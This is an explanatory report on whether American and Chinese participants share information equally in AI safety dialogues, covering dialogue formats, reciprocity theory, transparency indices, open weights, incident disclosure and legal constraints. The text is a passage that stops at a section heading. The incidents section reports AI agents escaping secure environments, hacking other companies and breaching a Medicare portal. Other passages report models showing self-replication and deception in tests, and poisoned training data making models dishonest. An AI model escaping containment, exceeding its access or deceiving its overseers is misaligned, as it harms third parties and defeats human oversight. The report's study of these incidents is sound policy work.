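# Reciprocity and unequal openness between American and Chinese participants in AI safety dialogues

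## What are the US–China AI safety dialogues, and what does openness mean in them?

The US–China AI safety dialogues are meetings in which American and Chinese officials, scientists and policy experts discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers include military systems that start or widen a conflict by mistake, AI that helps terrorists or criminals make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and systems that escape their operators' control. One unofficial series has run since 2019. The two governments held their first official talks in 2024, and in 2026 they agreed on a new official dialogue and a communication line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other.

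These dialogues are useful only if both sides share information. A delegation that describes its side's safety problems learns little if the other answers in generalities, and may conclude that its counterparts came only to listen. It is hard to establish whether the exchange really is unequal, because "openness" covers several different things and the rules of a meeting affect how much anyone can say.

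### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort such meetings by "track." Track 1 talks are between governments. Officials speak on instructions and other governments treat their words as policy, so officials usually leave out points their superiors have not cleared. Track 2 talks are between people outside government, such as academics, former officials and company researchers. In Track 1.5 talks, experts lead the discussion and serving officials attend in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas without committing their ministries.

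The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing on August 25, 2026, is an example of the mixed form. MLex reported in *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) that Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks sent representatives, that the American participants included the Asia Society, and that the agenda covered both AI and trade.

In Track 2, people can speak freely largely because no government is responsible for the result. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore ideas rather than policies and that governments have "total deniability in the outcomes." He also conceded that Track 2 can never claim better access than Track 1. People outside government can talk more freely, but they often know less about what their government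 is doing and cannot commit it to anything.

Many Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings also use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or which organization the speaker belongs to. Under this rule, a Chinese academic can criticize a ministry's testing requirements, or an American engineer can admit that a safeguard failed, with less fear that an employer will find out who said it. The rule also makes openness hard to measure. An outsider may learn what a meeting discussed without learning which delegation supplied the information, so much of the public evidence on which side shares more consists of participants' recollections.

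### The main unofficial series

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation, counted 11 rounds by January 2025. Yaqi Li counts 12 in a 2026 prize essay published by China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The teams meet in neutral countries, and two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, fund the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

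Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled in the 2025 Brookings discussion that the American and Chinese teams agreed to keep it private and published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most valuable memos dealt with the ways AI systems fail. If one side believes the other neither understands these failures nor guards against them, it has a reason to cut corners and field its own systems sooner. The memos weakened that reason by showing each team that its counterparts knew about the problems. Meserole was describing his own project, however, and the memos are evidence of what experts understood, not of what either military did.

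The teams also used fictional crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, and she deliberately left unclear which country's weapon it was. This let participants discuss escalation without describing their own forces. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their proposals revealed where each saw the biggest dangers.

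The best-known product of the dialogue is a glossary of AI terms, which first appeared in August 2024. For the first six terms, the teams compared definitions already published by agencies of their own governments, without trying to negotiate common ones. This helped each side understand the other's vocabulary without requiring new information about anyone's weapons or models. The participants also agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. Kahl spoke of this with pride, but the order of events does not show how much the unofficial talks contributed.

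The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve a different group, mainly leading AI scientists from China and Western countries. The Safe AI Forum, which grew out of the research group FAR.AI, hosts them. FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* lists the first three meetings, held at Ditchley Park in England (October 2023), in Beijing (March 2024) and in Venice (September 2024). China Focus also mentions sessions in Shanghai (July 2025) and London. At the Beijing meeting, the scientists agreed on five "red lines" that AI development should not cross, including systems that copy themselves autonomously and AI that helps develop weapons. A statement like this records its signers' views but not how close any laboratory's systems are to those lines.

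Chinese and Western experts also meet outside these two series. Concordia AI, a Beijing-registered social enterprise, hosted a forum on AI safety and governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025, according to China Focus. It has also done AI safety research with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

### The official talks

Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023. The main steps since then are these:

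- May 2024: Officials met in Geneva for the first government-to-government talks on AI, which went badly, in part because the two sides arrived with different expectations.
- May 2026: During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, he and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks again. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks in the intervening two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
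- September 2026: During Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and on an incident channel, a line through which each would tell the other about a serious AI accident or loss of control.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

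Little public information is available about these steps, even on basic points. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. On September 20, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York at which AI also came up. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on the AI discussion, which gives neither the topics discussed nor any result.

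The two governments also published slightly different versions of the September agreement. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026," while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote "in November 2026" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text still uses "AI." The leaders met in November, but AsiaOne's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no separate session of the new dialogue.

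### Five things a side can be open about

People who complain that the other side is not transparent may mean quite different things, so it helps to separate five kinds of information.

Intentions are what a side plans to do with AI and what it commits not to do. At the 2025 Brookings event, Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, said that many Chinese researchers and companies focus on practical applications rather than on artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. This information is useful, but it describes aims, which can change.

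Capabilities are what a side's systems can do. Some information about them is available without a dialogue. When a company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test, foreign researchers can measure its abilities themselves. They cannot do this with military systems or with commercial models that developers keep for internal use.

Safety practices are the tests, safeguards and procedures that a developer or government applies. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report. Participants can be partly open about these practices, as when a laboratory explains how it tests a model for dangerous abilities but keeps the results private.

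Information about incidents, or cases in which something has gone wrong, is more specific than a description of good practice and usually more embarrassing to disclose. The September agreement provides for a channel to share it, but the published terms do not specify which incidents count.

The last kind of information is about the speaker's authority. It includes whether a person is giving a private opinion, an institute's position or a government's, and whether anyone at home will act on what they agree to. In unofficial talks, the doubt is mostly about whether the speaker is independent. Li writes in China Focus that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author's position reflects independent analysis or a message from the state. Li is reporting a worry among Western participants and does not try to establish how often it is justified.

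In official talks, the doubt is more about which agencies represent each government. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side of the earlier talks and treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk. Beijing saw them more as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, and its science ministry and industry regulators had supporting roles. By 2026 both countries' trade negotiators were doing most of the coordination on AI, according to a Fudan University commentary that cites Reuters. A trade negotiator may be able to commit a government to further talks but have no power to order a laboratory to share its test results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that the backing of leaders produces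 "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models and authorize follow-through.

A government can be open about one of these matters and closed about another in the same announcement. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is right, both leaders stated an intention that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Yet neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outside observers do not know which weapons the promise covers, or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as "involved." The two governments have arguably been open about their intentions, but they have revealed almost nothing about their safety practices.

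### Specific, diffuse and relative reciprocity

Both governments say they want reciprocity. The Chinese text of the September agreement describes a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," and Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity." Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made reciprocity her first principle for AI cooperation, and listed incident reporting and model evaluation methods among the things to exchange. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she added that China would not accept a passive role in compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Her condition concerns who decides what a fair exchange is, which the official texts do not settle.

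The political scientist Robert Keohane defined reciprocity more exactly in "Reciprocity in International Relations" (1986), an article about cooperation between states in general. His definition requires contingency, meaning that each party responds to what the others have already done, returning good for good and bad for bad. It also requires equivalence, meaning that the things exchanged are of roughly equal value. Keohane distinguished two forms of reciprocity by how strictly the parties apply these requirements.

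In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange items of equivalent value in a fixed sequence. In AI talks, each government could hand over one incident report on the same day, and neither would hand over a second unless the other did too. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence loosely and set no strict order. Each contributes because it accepts a general standard of behavior and expects the exchange to balance over time. This loose timing suits a two-country dialogue, since one team might share a testing method this year and wait until next year for something similarly useful. Keohane also had in mind groups of states, where a country that helps one member may get help in return from another, but that part of the idea fits a two-country dialogue poorly.

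Keohane illustrated the difference with trade policy. Until 1923 the United States generally followed a conditional rule, under which a country could get a lower tariff that had been granted to another only by offering an equivalent concession. Under the unconditional rule that later became the basis of the world trading system, a country extends the lower tariff to all members without requiring a separate concession from each.

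Keohane saw weaknesses in both forms of reciprocity. When partners insist on strict exchange, they can quarrel over what is equivalent, and one act of retaliation can lead to another. Those who rely on diffuse reciprocity risk exploitation if the other side feels no obligation to give anything back. Participants in AI dialogues fear something similar when they suspect that they are sharing more information than they receive.

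Relative reciprocity is a further possibility, beyond Keohane's two types. Each side's disclosure still depends on the other's, but it is judged by what that side can reveal and how much harm revealing it would do, rather than by equal amounts. Suppose that laboratories in one country have recorded 40 serious incidents in a year and laboratories in the other have recorded 10. A one-for-one exchange stops after ten reports each, when the second country has disclosed everything and the first only a quarter. If each side reports half of its incidents, the totals are 20 and 5, which looks lopsided although the shares are the same. The potential harm would also change the calculation, because a report that merely embarrasses a company in one country might expose a military program in the other. However, neither government can see the other's full list, so a country could appear generous by understating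 how much it had to disclose.

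## How unequal is the openness, and in which direction?

American companies publish more than Chinese companies about how they test their models and what has gone wrong with them. But Chinese companies more often release the models themselves, so foreign researchers can examine them far more closely than the leading American systems. Neither government reveals much about its own testing or its military use of AI. This comparison rests on public documents, so it does not show which side shares more in closed meetings.

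### Safety practices

American developers describe their safety work mainly in two kinds of document. A system card is published with a new model and reports the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which abilities the company would consider dangerous and what it would do if a model acquired them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of such practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to June 3, 2026, and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, one of them from Beijing, graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

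| Company | Home country | Overall score | Information sharing | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (Google) | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | Yes |
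| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | D- | No |

The five American companies score 1.78 on a simple average, and the three Chinese companies score 0.74. Most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, even though it has published a safety framework and they have not. In risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, all three Chinese companies fail, while the top three American companies each get a C+.

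The American lead also depends on the type of document. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long specifications of how their models should behave, and none of the other seven companies does. Only Anthropic and xAI publish their products' system prompts, or standing instructions, while OpenAI, Google and Meta, like DeepSeek, do not.

The index can grade only what its reviewers can see, and the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. This is a bigger problem for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not answer the survey, than for Z.ai, which did. Some indicators also reward participation in Western-led schemes, such as reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the index notes that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Another indicator favors a Chinese company, Z.ai, whose chief executive signed an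 October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. The index leaves out Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

A company may not stick to the framework it publishes. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Outsiders could see these changes because the earlier pledges were public, but they have no such baseline for a Chinese company that never published a framework.

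Chinese companies release some information about their safety practices. By July 2025, 22 of them had signed voluntary commitments on matters such as safety teams and testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, collected examples of how the signatories carry out these commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that the resulting website summarized 43 common practices, but called these disclosures "relatively generic" and found little in them about individual companies.

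A more detailed document appeared in November 2026, after the index's cutoff. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai produced together, sets out how developers should decide whether to release a model's weights. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and recommends that developers suspend the release of any model in the red zone. It addresses developers in general, so it does not commit Z.ai to anything. It does describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then access widened, and Z.ai released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

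### Shanghai AI Lab's tests

The most extensive Chinese tests of dangerous abilities come from a research institute, Shanghai AI Lab. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Concordia AI counted 18 models in the study. The institute set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable outcomes. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

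*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas, using eight Chinese and five American models. In hacking exercises, models solved easy and moderately hard problems but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. Mixing 1–5% bad data into training was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partners have published another set of frontier-risk evaluations, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

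These reports name the models and explain the tests, so American experts can compare the results with their own. Singer (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, found the Shanghai results similar to his company's.

However, a research institute's tests of other organizations' models are no substitute for disclosure by the developers, because they don't show what Alibaba or Moonshot found before a launch or whether a bad result would have delayed it. American system cards address these questions more directly, but they have gaps too. The Future of Life Institute examined a flagship model from each of the nine companies and found that none of the companies had run a human uplift trial on that model, which would measure how much it helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review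 of their safety evaluations.

### Technical details

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure rather than safety. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and other inputs to a model, the model's properties, and its use and effects after release. The average score in December 2025 was 41. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although both release open weights. American companies' scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney, the lowest in the index, to 95 for IBM, the highest.

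American companies scored higher on average than the four non-American companies. The difference came mainly from information about what happens after a model's release, such as how people use it and how the company measures its effects. This finding is weak evidence about China specifically, because only two of those four companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese.

The index has other limits as a measure of the two countries. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the Stanford team compiled the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and three others, so those six scores depend partly on what the researchers could find. The models are also old by now. They include DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

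Large American developers have become less open by this measure. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year and Meta's by 29. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

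### Open weights and closed models

Chinese developers are generally more open about such facts because they more often release their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can inspect its structure. Six of the eight Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested had open weights, compared with one of the five American models. The other two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao, were closed. The researchers chose the models for variety, so these numbers are not market shares.

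The testing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows what open weights add. The model became available on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes for AI testing, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking skills and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average.

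Moonshot then released the weights and a technical report, so the security company Irregular could run the model on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Irregular's three sets of tests, which range from short technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. A Chinese laboratory cannot run closed models such as GPT-5.2 or Claude on its own machines. It can send them questions, as Shanghai AI Lab's researchers did, but it cannot inspect their weights or retrain them to see which abilities their safeguards conceal.

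Tse and colleagues point out that most open-weight releases omit the training data, code and procedures. The weights also do not show which safety tests the developer ran, which ones the model failed, or what the developer changed as a result.

Moonshot disclosed some of this, including a safety measure and an unflattering result, when it announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one.

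Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the account frank and unusual for a product launch, but noted that it was a launch post rather than a technical report and that nobody outside Moonshot could check the numbers until the weights came out. The weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders can now test the released model, but they cannot rerun the comparison with the version that scored 90.5% unless Moonshot releases that version too.

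The least visible American models are those that companies have not released. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. The American government sometimes sees new models before everyone else. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed. Companies also say little about the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

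Open weights reveal only the models a company chooses to release, so Chinese companies may also have stronger models internally. American secrecy probably matters more, though, because American companies have the most capable systems. It is reasonable for Chinese experts to complain about closed American models and for American experts to complain about missing Chinese safety reports.

### Incidents

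The difference in published incidents is large. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The most serious incidents of the summer involved two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how agents from both companies got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more details emerged in the following weeks.

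Disclosure was sometimes slow. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn about it until September. A three-month delay limits what an affected government can do in response.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on people who misuse their models. The Future of Life Institute lists nine from OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, and three from Anthropic in 2025. These reports are useful, but a company can publish them more easily than it can admit that its own system escaped control. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. They are less open about that exchange.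 The group announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but not which company had shared what.

The index lists no comparable series of public reports for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Its section on incident reporting mentions only their legal duty to inform the authorities. Elsewhere, the index refers to one Alibaba incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The reviewers thought the company handled it properly, and they also praised Alibaba for disclosing how prone its models are to misaligned behavior.

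This does not prove that Chinese companies have disclosed nothing else. The index's evidence ends before most of OpenAI's cases became public, and it omits several major Chinese developers. Outside China, the institute also found no commitment to report incidents from Mistral and only a general aim of public transparency from xAI. The number of published cases is also a poor guide to which country has more accidents, because a company that looks for failures and reports them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither.

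### What the law requires

State laws partly explain why American companies publish more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require these companies to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

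The frameworks are public, but incident reports go to the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws define such incidents narrowly:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
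- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not meet any of these conditions, so some of the cases OpenAI published may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to report serious incidents to any outside body.

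Chinese law relies more on private reports to regulators. Under Article 14 of China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers unlawful content must remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Rules on synthetic media impose a similar duty. Article 17 of the interim rules also requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments behind them.

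These Chinese duties mostly concern the content a model produces. The Future of Life Institute notes that the incident rule is not directly tied to catastrophic or frontier-safety events. Chinese regulators may therefore know a lot about how a company controls political content and much less about whether an agent has tried to evade its operators. They may also hold relevant safety information that no foreigner has seen, and a Chinese official at a dialogue may know it even though it is not public.

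The US federal government, which conducts the talks with China, had its own gap in October 2026, when it was still working out how to collect incident reports, though state laws already required some. That month, a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told one of its officials, Emil Michael, to establish mechanisms for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

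### What the governments reveal

Officials and experts in both countries speak fairly openly about the dangers that worry them. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by prominent officials and experts and found warnings from both countries about AI escaping human control. Because they looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that such concern exists in both countries but not how common it is. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

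The governments are less open about how they act on these concerns. Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI models in the summer of 2026 but decided not to publish it. So American officials published test results for a Chinese model but kept their own evaluation framework private.

China's official statements can be vague about who will carry out a policy. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, called for shared testing platforms and a global system for sharing threat information. Concordia AI pointed out that the plan appeared under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and named no government body to implement it. The organizers also released only a summary of Premier Li Qiang's speech, although the full version covered some of the topics in more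 depth.

Even an institution's official standing can take time to become clear. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It debuted in February 2025, but no official publicly confirmed that it had the government's support until July. An American who met its members in the spring would have had to guess how close they were to the state.

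### What is known about the meetings themselves

Public documents cannot establish who discloses more in private conversations, and the closest comparative studies do not measure it. Wasil and Durgin say their work gives no insight into private discussions among policymakers. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations and examined what each country tells its domestic audience. The claim that one side shares more in AI dialogues therefore rests on participants' accounts.

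Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, gives one of the more specific accounts. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to the official talks in Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Americans may well have had more to say about testing and come home feeling that they had learned little in return. But Singer describes who attended and what they wanted to discuss, and does not compare what the two delegations revealed. His account is also an American one, and a Chinese participant might remember that the Americans refused to explain their export policy.

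The public record could distort these impressions. Suppose an American engineer spends an hour explaining a test that her company has already described in a system card, and her Chinese counterpart then spends five minutes on a test that his company has never mentioned in public. He has said less than she has, but he has disclosed more new information and probably taken a greater personal risk. A fair count would have to exclude anything the other side could have read beforehand. It would also have to distinguish a delegation bound by secrecy laws or official instructions from one that was free to speak and chose not to.

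## Why does each side hold back?

A Chinese expert who says little at a dialogue may not be free to say more, or may believe that saying more would harm China. Organizers can help a speaker who fears the consequences of a frank remark by keeping the meeting confidential, but confidentiality won't persuade a government that thinks disclosure itself is dangerous. Americans hold back too, partly for the same reasons. Most of the evidence comes from participants and analysts, who may judge their own side's silence more kindly than the other's.

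### Constraints on Chinese speakers

Chinese participants in unofficial talks often have closer links to their government than the Americans do. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), who were advising organizers of such dialogues, expected this to affect meetings because it could limit what Chinese participants say and change how foreigners interpret their words. In *International AI safety dialogues*, they reasoned that the Chinese government has more political influence over universities and companies than the US government does and is more involved in developing advanced AI. Their example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental laboratory that receives money from the central and city governments and was then one of the leading developers of large models. They thought the United States arguably had no equivalent.

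The researchers based this prediction on how Chinese institutions work and did not compare what people said in meetings. They did not think organizers should exclude Chinese participants because of their government ties. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear weapons that began during the Cold War, also had closer links to their government than the Americans did. Such links can be useful. In his China Focus essay, Li argues that Chinese researchers' proximity to the state gives them more direct influence on policy at home. A well-connected speaker may know more and have more influence than an American professor, but be less free to talk.

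Chinese law sets firmer limits. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, protects state secrets and "other" documents, data and materials that concern national security and interests, but does not define exactly what these are. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also requires government bodies and institutions to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A researcher may not know whether an unpublished test result or the story of an accident falls under these rules, so it is safer to repeat what is already public.

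Travel rules affect who can attend dialogues. In September 2026, China introduced exit bans for people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported wider restrictions on AI specialists, as summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since the start of the year. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's permission, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later ordered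 it to undo.

The travel rules are meant to prevent leaks and emigration rather than to restrict safety dialogues. But the Brookings–Tsinghua teams meet in neutral countries, so a scientist from a Chinese laboratory might need official approval to attend. The people who get approval may be those the authorities trust to be discreet.

American officials complain more about prepared positions. Seth Center, the former State Department official who led the American team in the 2024 talks, said China's heavily "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Other American veterans of the talks said it was hard to ensure that Chinese participants had authority to negotiate and would not just repeat talking points. The Americans also found it harder to know whom to negotiate with because several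 Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI.

Singer's contrast between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy experts in Geneva needs some qualification, because China also sent technical agencies. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the Chinese science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the state planning commission among the participants, along with the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The list does not show how much officials from the technical agencies spoke.

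Karman Lucero, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, wrote in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that the North America and Oceania department of China's foreign ministry leads these talks. Beijing treated the Geneva meeting mainly as a matter of US–China relations, so a science ministry official who volunteered technical details would have departed from the meeting's purpose.

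China's lack of a public agenda may also encourage scripted answers, because delegates responding to the other side's agenda have more reason to read from their notes. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings, wrote in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had not yet publicly set out clear objectives for the renewed talks, so the United States was shaping much of the agenda.

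Individuals also have to consider their careers. Lucero wrote in 2024 that few people in China dared to contradict national policy. He said that AI experts and company heads had had little influence on the official position since the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, although they still argued constantly among themselves. Two years later, Xiao saw more willingness to speak in public. She pointed to Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, both of whom had discussed artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation. But saying that evaluation matters is much safer than telling foreigners that your company's model failed a safety test.

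Speakers may also assume that someone is taking notes for a government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes a former senior US official who was sure that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. A Chinese participant might mind much more, since the same person could report what the Chinese side said.

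### The weaker side's case for secrecy

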